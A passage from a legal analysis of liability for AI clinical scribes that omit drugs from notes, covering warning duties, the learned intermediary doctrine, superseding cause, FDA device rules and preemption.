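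*Lowe* shows how little evidence a plaintiff may need to get this claim to a jury. In 2009 a physician at another hospital told Cerner that its software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day. Cerner responded by making the start time brighter on that hospital's screens. The district court treated the complaint as a request for a different font color, partly because it reported no injury. The appeals court held that the complaint was enough to show that Cerner was on notice of the danger.

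A scribe vendor may have much more information than Cerner had. The vendor at UC Davis could compare drafts with final notes to measure how much physicians changed. If a vendor's data showed that physicians repeatedly added missing drugs, a plaintiff could present each correction as a small complaint. But the vendor would not see the omissions physicians failed to correct.

The warning also has to reach the people who use the software. The appeals court treated Booth as a user of Cerner's software even though the hospital had bought it, so a scribe vendor might need to do more than describe its software's limits in a document for the hospital's purchasing department. The vendor could argue that a large hospital is a sophisticated user that can warn its own staff. Cerner had not raised that defense in its motion, and the appeals court said Cerner would have to prove it if it raised it later.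 A vendor that warned physicians might also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, under which makers of prescription drugs and devices can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the clinician.

Causation is the hardest part of the claim. The court in *Garcia* noted that in Florida a plaintiff who didn't read the existing warning cannot blame the injury on its wording. The vendor would similarly argue that a physician who did not read a one-page draft probably would not have read the manual either. A prompt at signing would be harder to miss, but a patient who argues for one is asking for a change in the design.

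### The settlement over Pieces Technologies' accuracy claims

A vendor's advertising can undermine its warnings. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries within hospital records. In September 2024, it settled allegations that it had misled hospitals about the software's accuracy, according to a Texas Attorney General press release from that month. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

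Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also advertised a "critical" rate of less than 0.001%, which is the same fraction. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate". Physicians in the UC Davis pilot found about one serious fabrication for every 40 drafts. The pilot used a different kind of product and defined serious errors differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that the Pieces figure was false, but it does suggest that a hospital should ask how a vendor arrived at such a low number.

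The five-year agreement carried no financial penalty, according to HIPAA Journal. Pieces must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients. If it advertises accuracy metrics, it must explain what they mean or have a third party substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute, and the attorney general's announcement does not mention an injured patient.

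The woman on warfarin would not have seen a scribe vendor's advertisement, but her lawyer could still use it. Accuracy claims affect what physicians and hospitals reasonably expect from the software. They might also explain why a physician felt safe signing quickly, which would help connect the vendor's conduct to the careless signature. However, a hallucination rate usually doesn't count omissions, so a vendor could advertise an accurate rate for a scribe that regularly leaves out drugs.

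### The vendor's best defenses

A vendor can argue that a language model generates text by probability and will sometimes be wrong, however carefully the company builds it. Wilkinson's dissent quotes an earlier Virginia decision that a manufacturer need not market "an accident-proof product". The argument is a good answer to the claim that a single omission proves a defect.

The argument is weaker for less accurate products. Anderson and colleagues found wide differences in accuracy between scribes, so a vendor near the bottom of that range could not blame all of its errors on the nature of the technology. The defense also doesn't explain why the vendor left out a separate check for missing drugs. Lanphear notes that a company can cite compliance with the state of the art as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that its product was not defective.

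The vendor could next point to its contract and user instructions, which may say that drafts can contain errors. Those terms may matter in a dispute with the hospital, but the patient never agreed to them. Lanphear cautions that a disclaimer may not be enough if the product's design encourages the use it warns against. Etkin and Joralemon point out that the terms of service in *Garcia* did not prevent the court from treating the app as a product. A vendor would also have trouble explaining under cross-examination why it advertised large time savings while its instructions required a slow, line-by-line review.

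The vendor's best defense is that it supplies only a draft and designed the product for human review. Lanphear writes that causation may be the strongest defense for developers of AI health tools, and the facts of the warfarin case support it. The physician heard about the warfarin and signed within seconds, so a jury could reasonably put most of the fault on the physician.

But a vendor that relies on clinicians to catch errors has to consider how they actually review drafts. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, most of the physicians missed each planted error. The patient could use that study to argue that careless review is foreseeable. In many states, telling users to be careful doesn't excuse a company that could reasonably have built a safer product.

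The most useful evidence on the vendor's liability would be a test in which clinicians reviewed drafts with drugs deliberately left out. If nearly all of them noticed the omissions, the vendor could argue that its design works and that this physician used it badly. If most of them missed the omissions and the vendor changed nothing, the results would be the patient's strongest evidence. A vendor that never ran such a test would have to defend a safety measure it had not tested.

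Even a small share of the fault could be expensive for the vendor. In states where a patient can collect the full award from any defendant at fault, a vendor with 10% of the fault might have to pay the entire award and then seek contributions from the hospital and the physicians.

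## The learned intermediary doctrine and whether it protects scribe vendors

A scribe vendor that blames the physician for missing an error might invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets makers of prescription drugs and devices warn the clinician instead of the patient. The vendor would argue that it told physicians to review their drafts and owed the patient no separate warning.

The doctrine would probably not protect scribe vendors much. Courts developed it for treatments that a clinician chooses for a patient, and it is a defense only to claims about warnings. Even if a court extended it to AI scribes, a patient could still argue that the vendor failed to warn her physician or designed the software badly.

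### The rule and its reasons

The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a 1974 federal appeals decision. The court reasoned that prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, so a physician has to weigh the benefits and dangers for each patient. It called the physician's choice an "individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". Courts still rely on this passage, as Justice McHaney of the Illinois Appellate Court did in *Watson v. Mead Johnson & Company, LLC* (2026).

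Wyeth lost the case, however. A nurse at a Texas clinic had given Wyeth's polio vaccine to a baby, who then developed polio. No doctor had weighed the risks for that child, so the company could not rely on a doctor to pass on its warning.

Section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law (1998) includes the doctrine. Makers of prescription-only drugs and devices must give reasonable warnings to clinicians who are in a position to reduce the risk. They must warn patients directly if they know, or have reason to know, that clinicians will not be in that position. Every state has adopted some version of the doctrine, according to a court decision quoted in Drug & Device Law's *Learned Intermediary*, a collection of posts by lawyers who defend drug and device makers.

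The doctrine has limits even for prescription products. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), Justice Groban wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the doctrine does not give manufacturers immunity. It determines only who should receive the warning, so a manufacturer that fails to warn the physician adequately can still be liable to the patient, in negligence or strict liability.

In the warfarin case, the patient's best claim about warnings is that the vendor never told her physician how often drafts omit newly mentioned drugs. The doctrine doesn't defeat that claim, because it requires the vendor to warn the physician.

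### *Himes* and the effect of a better warning

A patient who proves that a warning was inadequate must also prove that a better one would have prevented the injury. *Himes* changed how a patient in California can prove the second point. Michelle Himes had severe depression that had not improved on at least nine drugs. Her physician treated her 26 times with electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a brief electric current through the head to cause a seizure. She alleged that she was warned only of short-term memory loss but suffered permanent brain damage and amnesia.

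Somatics, which made the device, argued that a stronger warning would have made no difference because her physician would still have recommended the treatment. A federal appeals court agreed that he would have, but asked the California Supreme Court whether that ended the case.

It did not. Groban explained that a patient can instead show that the physician would have relayed the stronger warning to her and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. The jury must take into account that the physician would still have recommended the treatment. The patient's own testimony that she would have refused is not enough, because hindsight may influence it.

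The woman on warfarin could usually make her case without this second route, by arguing that a specific warning would have led her physician to check the medication list. If the physician testified that no warning would have changed how they reviewed notes, she might argue that they would at least have told her about the risk, and that she could then have asked them not to use the scribe or checked the list herself. But *Himes* concerned a patient's decision to refuse treatment, and the court limited its causation test to prescription drugs and devices.

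The court also left open two questions that would matter in her case. It did not decide whether the causal link would break if, as Somatics claimed, the physician had never read its materials, or how a physician's negligence in reading or communicating a warning might affect the analysis. A vendor would raise both points if the physician had signed the note within seconds.

### Nobody prescribes an AI scribe

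The hospital buys the AI scribe and the physician uses it to write a note, but nobody prescribes it to the patient. Under the Restatement's definition, the lack of a prescription would by itself keep most scribes outside the doctrine.

Vendors could cite the Illinois ruling in *Watson* to argue that the learned intermediary doctrine doesn't require a prescription. Chance Dean was born in March 2020, more than two months early. Hospital staff fed him a cow's-milk formula made by Mead Johnson, and he died at 25 days old of necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe inflammation of the bowel. His mother argued that the formula had caused the disease and that the company had failed to warn of the risk, and a jury awarded her $60 million.

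The appeals court ordered a new trial. The formula was not a prescription product, but McHaney wrote that this was "not dispositive". The hospital had obtained the formula directly from the company, and Chance could receive it only on the orders of his doctors, who had weighed its risks against his nutritional needs. The company's duty was therefore to warn the doctors, and the trial judge had been wrong to tell the jury that the company also had a duty to warn the mother.

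Yeary (2026) believes the Illinois decision was the first appellate ruling on whether the doctrine covers infant formula used in hospitals. National Law Review reports that a Florida trial judge also relied heavily on the doctrine in dismissing a similar suit. Courts in other states may disagree, but the Illinois decision shows that a court may consider how clinicians use a product as well as how the law classifies it.

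An AI scribe is similar in that the hospital supplies it and the physician decides whether to use it for a particular visit. But Chance's doctors chose the formula as part of his treatment and considered what it might do to him. A physician who turns on a scribe is choosing how to document the visit, usually without considering whether the software is riskier for this patient than for the last one. If physicians weighed that risk for each patient, for example by turning the scribe off for people with complicated drug histories, the vendor's comparison would be stronger.

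### A missing drug is not a side effect

Drug and device warnings usually describe a risk that remains even when the physician makes no mistake. A patient with severe depression might reasonably accept some risk of memory loss in return for relief. As intermediary, the physician is supposed to explain that trade-off and recommend a choice.

The doctrine assumes a physician who is weighing a treatment's risks against its benefits, but the woman on warfarin needed the physician to find an error. She gained nothing from the omission, and the physician could have removed the danger by adding one word to the draft.

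Her physician could not have learned from a general warning that drafts may contain errors that this draft omitted warfarin. The vendor could fairly answer that drug labels have the same limitation. A label may warn that a drug causes bleeding in one patient in 1,000, and courts don't treat that warning as inadequate because physicians can't tell from it which patient will bleed.

The drug label is still useful because the physician can act on it by choosing another drug, lowering the dose or ordering blood tests. A warning about an AI scribe should be judged in the same way. An instruction to check for newly mentioned drugs would be specific enough to pass that test, but "Review for accuracy" would not.

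Drug-warning law already gives manufacturers a reason to be specific. Applying Texas law, the Fifth Circuit explained that juries usually decide whether a warning is adequate, but that in prescription drug cases under the doctrine, a warning is adequate as a matter of law if it "specifically mentions the circumstances complained of". If a court applied that rule to scribes, a vendor that had warned about omitted drugs might defeat the warning claim before trial, while one that had said only that AI can make mistakes would have a much weaker argument.

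Manufacturers also don't have to warn about risks that the medical community already knows. But physicians may know that a risk exists without knowing how large it is. The trial judge in *Watson* let the case go to a jury partly out of concern that the doctors had not known how much the formula increased the risk. Similarly, a physician may have heard that scribes sometimes omit things without knowing how often.

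### Could the vendor have to warn the patient?

One reason for the doctrine is that patients cannot easily evaluate technical information about a drug. Groban noted the concern that a patient warned directly might refuse a treatment she needs.

That reason is much weaker for an AI scribe. The woman knew she was taking warfarin and needed no medical training to see that it was missing from a list. A message asking her to check her medicines in the visit summary would have been easy to understand and would not have frightened her away from treatment.

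She could also rely on the Restatement's exception for cases in which clinicians are not in a position to reduce the risk. If the vendor knew that physicians routinely signed drafts without noticing missing drugs, she could argue that warning physicians alone was not enough. The vendor would answer that a physician who was in the room is always in a position to correct the note, and a court might well agree. Her argument would be stronger if the hospital's schedule left almost no time for review and the vendor knew it.

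### The clinician was in the room

The vendor's strongest reply is that the clinician heard the conversation. A physician prescribing a new drug depends on the manufacturer for most of what is known about its dangers, but a physician reviewing a draft note knows things the vendor does not, including what the patient said and meant and what the examination showed. The vendor could argue that if the law should place responsibility on the person best able to prevent the harm, the doctrine fits scribes even better than drugs.

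This reply also answers some of the academic criticism of applying the doctrine to AI. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that courts may defer too much to physicians' expertise and FDA decisions, which would make patients injured by AI medical devices less likely to be compensated. Etkin and Joralemon cite the article to support the doubt that a physician can be a meaningful intermediary when she can't understand the system's reasoning.

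The opacity of AI systems is a weaker objection to applying the learned intermediary doctrine to scribes than to diagnostic software. A physician can compare a draft note with the visit without knowing how the language model works, but may have no independent way to check an unexplained diagnosis from an AI system.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) makes a related criticism of the doctrine, which assumes that the clinician is better placed than the manufacturer to judge what a warning means for an individual patient. Xu argues that generative AI can reverse this, because a developer may be better able than a busy clinician to detect a fluent but invented justification. Xu's main example is a system that recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner and cites a guideline that doesn't exist. The physician has to look up the real guideline to catch that error, but can catch the missing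 warfarin just by remembering the visit.

But catching errors in a draft is harder than "only" suggests. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, most physicians missed each planted error, and when a draft omits something, the reader has no statement to question. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes law professor W. Nicholson Price II's argument that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI. Lack of time is the more serious problem when clinicians review notes drafted by AI scribes.

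The colleague who prescribed the antibiotic was not in the room, so they had no memory of the conversation to compare with the note. The vendor's reply explains only why the first physician should have corrected it. This also differs from an ordinary prescription, where the physician who receives the warning decides on the treatment.

The clinician's presence is strong evidence that the clinician was careless, but it does not show that the vendor gave the adequate warning the doctrine requires.

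### AI behind the clinician and AI that advises patients

Etkin and Joralemon distinguish two ways in which AI can influence prescribing. In the first, the AI assists the clinician, for example by flagging a drug interaction or suggesting a dose in the patient's record. The clinician still decides what reaches the patient, so the doctrine may protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient without a clinician in between, so the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies.

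A scribe that drafts a note for review belongs in the first group, which helps the vendor. But Etkin and Joralemon say only that the doctrine "may" apply to this group, and their examples are tools that advise on treatment. Software that records a conversation is further from what the doctrine originally covered than software that recommends a dose.

Some scribes also write summaries for patients. A clinician who reads the summary before it goes out is still an intermediary, but a summary that the software sends automatically reaches the patient directly. If an automatically sent summary left out an instruction to stop taking a drug, and the patient kept taking it, the vendor could not say that a clinician had evaluated the summary for the patient. Whether the doctrine covers a given product could therefore depend on how the hospital set it up.

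### How the idea entered software contracts

Vendors of medical record software used the idea long before AI scribes. Ross Koppel, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Kreda, a software designer, described the practice in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in March 2009. According to Penn Medicine, they wrote that vendors relied on "learned intermediary" clauses that made clinicians responsible for catching errors caused by faulty software. Many contracts also had hold-harmless clauses, in which the customer agrees not to hold the vendor liable.

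The vendors reasoned that they could not practice medicine, so clinicians should find any mistakes. Koppel and Kreda gave examples of errors that clinicians might not foresee. One program confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses by weight, and another wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. A third miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. If a trauma team had not caught that error, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm.

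These clauses shift more responsibility to clinicians than the doctrine does. The doctrine protects a drug maker only if it warns physicians about a danger, but the clauses made clinicians responsible even for faults that nobody had told them about. Most contracts also prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing problems with the software, even to other customers, so a hospital that discovered the weight error could not freely warn others.

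Koppel and Kreda accepted that vendors should not be responsible when users misused the software or when nobody could have known the relevant medical facts in advance. But they proposed that professional organizations oppose blanket hold-harmless clauses and that Congress recognize vendors' responsibility for safety. The American Medical Informatics Association later said that hold-harmless clauses were unethical, according to CAP Today's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (2011).

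Calling the physician a "learned intermediary" in a scribe vendor's contract doesn't make the doctrine apply to a patient's claim, because patients don't sign these contracts. A legislature could give vendors similar protection, as some recent bills propose.

Koppel was later an expert for the plaintiff in *Lowe v. Cerner*. Neither opinion in that case mentions the learned intermediary doctrine, even though the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit was deciding whether a jury could find that Cerner should have warned the surgeon.

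### Superseding cause

A vendor that wants to blame the physician can argue more directly that the physician's conduct was a superseding cause, which is a later act that replaces the defendant's negligence as the legal cause of the injury. Unlike the learned intermediary doctrine, this defense can defeat design claims as well as claims about warnings.

This defense is also hard to prove. The vendor would say that no reasonable company could expect a physician to hear about warfarin and then sign a note without reading it. The patient would say that review is part of the product's design, so the vendor should have planned for physicians failing to do it. She would ask for the vendor's data on how quickly physicians sign. If physicians sign thousands of notes within seconds each, the vendor would have difficulty arguing that this signature was extraordinary.

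The vendor would find the strict Virginia test in *Lowe* especially hard to meet when the physician's mistake was accepting the vendor's draft. The vendor would have a better chance if the physician had seen and dismissed a prompt that named warfarin.

Superseding cause can sometimes protect a physician instead. In a Maryland case, a patient died in 2012 after treatment with a drug from a compounding pharmacy, and the defense presented evidence that the pharmacy had failed to sterilize it. The jury found the physician negligent but decided the pharmacy's negligence was a superseding cause, so she was not liable, according to Franklin & Prokopik's *Abingdon Physician's Negligence Superseded by Pharmacy's Negligence in Wrongful Death Action*. Chief Judge Wells's appeals opinion (2022) upheld the trial judge's decision to let the jury consider that defense.

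This is less useful to the physician in the warfarin case because the AI scribe's omission came before the signature, when the physician could still correct it. The pharmacy's alleged failure came after the Maryland physician had ordered the drug.

### Sophisticated users and buyers

A vendor could also argue that its customers already understood the danger. California recognizes two versions of this defense. Under one, the sophisticated user defense, a company need not warn people whose training means they know or should know about a risk. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court applied it to a claim by an air-conditioning technician who said he had not been warned that heating a refrigerant could produce a toxic gas.

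Under the sophisticated intermediary defense, a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer that already knows of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who use the product. In *Himes*, Groban described this defense as distinct from the learned intermediary doctrine. The defense doesn't depend on a prescription or a medical judgment, so it suits cases where a hospital buys software for its staff.

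Both defenses depend on what the customer knew. Medical training teaches physicians about warfarin, but not about when a language model leaves it out of a note. A physician who had corrected the same kind of omission many times would be a sophisticated user, while a new user might not be. A hospital that had audited its notes against recordings would know far more than one that had read only the vendor's brochure.

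The vendor can strengthen this defense by giving hospitals its own figures on omitted drugs and asking them to train their physicians to look for these omissions. It would then need evidence that it was reasonable to rely on the hospital to do this. The defense would be weaker if the hospital told the vendor it had no time for training, or if the vendor could see that physicians were still signing notes within seconds. Even fully informing the hospital would not defeat a claim that the vendor should have built a check for missing drugs.

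## FDA rules and why most AI scribes fall outside them

Federal law blocks many injury claims against makers of some medical devices, which gives them a stronger defense than having warned the physician. Scribe vendors generally can't use this defense, because an AI scribe that only drafts notes is probably not a medical device. The vendor avoids FDA review, but it also has no federal protection when a patient sues under state law.

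### What makes software a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing a disease or other condition, or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body can also qualify. Software can meet this definition without being part of a machine, in which case regulators call it software as a medical device.

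Whether an AI scribe is a medical device depends on its intended use. FDA determines this from what the company says about the product and how it designs and distributes it, according to the agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee. A vendor that sells its scribe only as a tool for writing notes has a good argument that the product is not a device. The argument would be weaker if the vendor also advertised that the scribe catches diagnoses physicians miss.

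In the same paper, FDA gave clinical documentation as an example of an administrative use of generative AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise concluded that a tool that "merely transcribes clinical notes" would probably fall outside FDA's oversight. Britain and the European Union have their own device rules and may treat such tools differently.

A note can affect treatment without being a device. The colleague relied on the note about the woman on warfarin when choosing an antibiotic, but clinicians also rely on typed and handwritten notes, which nobody regards as devices.

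Congress narrowed FDA's role further in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o). Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* lists the five kinds of software the section excludes: administrative software, wellness apps, electronic health records, software that stores or displays data such as lab results, and some clinical decision support.

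Congress did not write these exclusions with AI scribes in mind. The administrative exclusion most clearly covers tasks such as billing and scheduling. The records exclusion covers software that stores, transfers, displays or converts the format of records equivalent to a paper chart, unless its purpose is to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. A patient's lawyer could argue that a scribe interprets the conversation when it selects what to leave out. The vendor would answer that the scribe does so to write a note, not to make a diagnosis. A standalone scribe might also fail the condition that the records be part of federally certified health software, but it needs an exclusion only if it would otherwise meet the definition of a device.

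FDA's 2024 paper raised the possibility that a product meant to summarize a visit might hallucinate a diagnosis nobody had raised, and would then be supplying a diagnosis instead of summarizing one. Omissions, the most common errors in drafts, give FDA less reason than fabrications do to treat the software as a device, because leaving out warfarin, for example, doesn't make a scribe look any more like a diagnostic tool.

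### The January 2026 guidance on decision support

A scribe that also gives clinical advice would need the exclusion for decision support software, which has four conditions:

- The software does not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms and individual test results.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
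- It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that it revised on January 6, 2026. The full text, with a minor correction from January 29, is in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains that the main change concerns software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Under the 2022 version, FDA treated such software as a device, along with software that gave a risk score for a specific disease. FDA still considers a single recommendation too specific for the exclusion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other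 conditions. FDA gives examples but no general test for when only one option is appropriate.

Software covered by this policy is still legally a device. FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it could start enforcing them without a new law.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, as saying the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, and calls it unusual that FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes FDA's actions that week as a significant shift. The guidance mentions AI only in passing and does not discuss scribes. The revision makes little difference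 to a scribe that only drafts notes, but it gives vendors more freedom to add advice.

### Adding features to a scribe

A scribe that lists possible diagnoses based on what the patient said could qualify for the exclusion, and one that suggests a single diagnosis could fall under the new enforcement policy if the alternatives were highly improbable. In both cases, the physician must be able to see the basis for the suggestion. FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation in plain language and show which patient information was missing. In one of its examples, FDA considers a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram to be a device, partly because physicians can't tell which information influenced the recommendation. A scribe that added "likely pneumonia" to the draft without showing the basis for it would have the same problem.

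Whether a scribe counts as a device also depends on how it uses sound. FDA treats software that analyzes a person's cough or speech to diagnose bronchitis as a device. Converting speech into text is different, but a scribe that analyzed the patient's voice for signs of illness would probably be a device.

If a physician says she will prescribe amoxicillin and the scribe prepares the order, the software is arguably recording her decision, but if it proposes an antibiotic nobody mentioned, it is giving advice. FDA's enforcement policy covers software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The policy would not cover a scribe designed to replace the physician's judgment by placing the order itself.

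Whether FDA regulates a risk score can depend on the time frame it covers. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. FDA would also regulate an alarm for stroke or sepsis, because a professional who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm.

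The exclusion doesn't cover recommendations to patients. Software that repeats the physician's instructions in a visit summary is still producing documentation, but if it adds its own treatment advice, that function could be a device.

The safety check proposed earlier, which compares the drugs named in the transcript with those in the draft, would probably not make a scribe a device. FDA's examples of unregulated functions include medication reconciliation (comparing lists of a patient's drugs) and drug interaction warnings, so a vendor would have trouble arguing that it left out the check to avoid FDA review.

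FDA assesses each function of a product separately. A single product could therefore contain a regulated sepsis alarm and an unregulated note-drafting tool.

### No review and no injury reports

FDA reviews devices according to their risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. Makers of lower-risk devices can often use the 510(k) process instead, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no equivalent exists, they can use the De Novo process for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale, so even if a scribe counted as a device, FDA might not review it.

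FDA does not review a scribe that is not a device, and the vendor has no duty under the device rules to register the product, follow FDA's quality rules or report injuries. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and FDA publishes many of these reports in a database.

The missing reports could matter in a lawsuit. In the *Dickson* case, discussed below, the plaintiff could cite a rise in reported injuries linked to a glucose monitor, from 226 in 2018 to 2,822 in 2023. The figures didn't help her because they didn't show what had caused the injuries. But a lawyer for the woman on warfarin would have no such database to search for complaints about drugs missing from notes, and would have to get them from the vendor during the lawsuit. In *Lowe*, a single earlier complaint was enough to let a jury decide whether the company knew of the danger.

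### When federal law blocks an injury claim

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Since 1976, a federal statute has barred states from imposing safety requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The statute can block injury claims as well as state regulations, because a verdict that a design was unsafe in effect requires the company to change it.

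The Supreme Court allowed such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. FDA had cleared it through the 510(k) process, which then took the agency an average of 20 hours per device, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The Court reasoned that FDA had checked whether the pacemaker was equivalent to older devices, not whether it was safe, and had not required a particular design.

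*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the company could not change the design in ways that affected safety without FDA's permission. The Court held that this approval imposed federal requirements, and that Riegel's claims were barred because they would add to those requirements. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the company broke the federal rules and state law provides a matching claim.

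Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024) point out in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?* that the Supreme Court has not decided how these cases apply to De Novo devices, a growing class that may incorporate AI.

Judge James Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana ruled for the manufacturer of a De Novo device in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* (2024). Katelyn Dickson, who had type 1 diabetes, wore a Dexcom G6 glucose monitor. She alleged that she crashed her car because it failed to warn her of dangerously low blood sugar. When FDA authorized the monitor, it set requirements for that type of device, called special controls, on matters such as accuracy testing and labeling.

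Cain held that Dickson's claims about design and warnings would add to those requirements. In July 2024 he dismissed most of the case but let her amend her claim about warnings. He dismissed the amended claim in September, partly because she had not identified new information showing a different or greater risk than FDA had already considered.

Tauber (2024), a lawyer who defends manufacturers, welcomed the July ruling. A reasonable argument for the ruling is that special controls are specific federal requirements, like those in *Riegel*. But De Novo review is less rigorous than premarket approval, and a patient could argue that Congress did not mean to give up state injury claims in return for that review. A federal court in California also ruled for Dexcom in a G6 case in August 2024, but trial court decisions don't bind other courts.

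A scribe vendor could benefit from *Dickson* only if FDA regulated part of its product. If the vendor added a diagnostic feature and obtained De Novo authorization with special controls for it, the vendor could argue for preemption when that feature missed a diagnosis. The woman on warfarin could still sue over the omission from her note, because FDA would not have set requirements for note drafting. A feature that FDA chose not to regulate would give the vendor no better defense, because no specific federal requirements would apply to that feature either.

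The Supreme Court relied on *Riegel* again in 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a pesticide case. According to *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, the Court called the pesticide and device preemption clauses "nearly identical". The firm treats the decision as useful precedent for device cases. But even a broad reading of the device clause doesn't help a company whose product is not a device.

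The vendor might argue instead that the federal government deliberately left scribes unregulated, and that state courts should not regulate them through verdicts. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). The Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards on motorboats, but the family of a woman killed by a propeller could still sue the manufacturer for not fitting one.

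### The assumption that clinicians review the output

The exclusion for decision support applies only to software intended to let professionals review a recommendation and rely on their own judgment. FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can do this, but it doesn't require every vendor to show that professionals actually review the output.

FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on software, which includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA notes that this bias increases when a decision is urgent, and for that reason keeps software for urgent decisions under regulation. The guidance does not discuss a routine clinic where the physician has 20 patients to see and signs each note within seconds.

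In court, a vendor could use FDA's assumption against the physician. It might argue that FDA leaves this kind of software alone because physicians check the output, so the company could reasonably rely on them to do so. A judge or jury that accepted this argument would be treating FDA's assumption as a fact. No court is known to have accepted this argument for an AI scribe.

The patient can rightly answer that FDA has not found that physicians catch omissions in AI-drafted notes. FDA would not reach the condition about independent review for a scribe that only drafts notes, because that product is not a device. The experiment in which most physicians missed each planted error is much better evidence of what vendors can expect.

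The warfarin case also shows how one unregulated program can depend on another. Software that warns of drug interactions usually falls outside the FDA's rules because a professional can review its warnings. But the scribe's omission kept warfarin out of the record, so the colleague would have seen no warning to review.

### Should FDA review AI scribes?

Makary said in January 2026 that regulators should "get out of the way" where oversight is not warranted, according to OncoDaily's *What the FDA's New Guidance Signals*. Applied to scribes, this general argument for restraint is that physicians have long used typists without the FDA's involvement, and that AI drafts may be no worse than notes tired physicians write themselves. Review would also cost money and could delay improvements, and patients injured by a bad product can still sue.

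Premarket review also works poorly for software that is updated often. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that a study before launch tests only one version of the model, while monitoring after launch can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device companies, but the point is sound, because a scribe that passed a test in January might run on a different model by June.

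FDA has little experience reviewing generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics describes a possible exception, an UpDoc product with a narrow, clinician-supervised language model function, which FDA cleared in December 2025.

One argument for reviewing AI scribes is that lawsuits come only after somebody is hurt and require the patient to trace the injury to the note. Hospitals can't fully make up for this. Small practices lack the resources to test products, and published comparisons may not show how each vendor's product did. Independent tests with published results would help even hospitals that are never sued.

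In a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA described tests that would suit AI scribes. According to Innolitics, the paper's proposals include testing the finished product instead of the underlying model, running it repeatedly on the same task, and checking how well it handles different accents and dialects. After launch, independent clinicians could review samples of its real output, but they would also need the recording or transcript to catch omissions.

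But FDA proposed these tests for devices, and Innolitics reports that FDA's discussion paper treats documentation tools as possibly not devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticizes the discussion paper for not explaining which generative AI functions are devices.

The case for a duty to report serious errors is stronger than the case for premarket approval. Reporting would cost vendors less, would not delay updates, and could reveal that the same scribe was leaving out drugs at several hospitals. FDA would probably need new authority from Congress to require it for a product that is not a device. Section 520(o) lets the government bring some excluded software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but this only removes the exclusion. FDA would still have to show that a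 note-drafting tool met the definition of a device.

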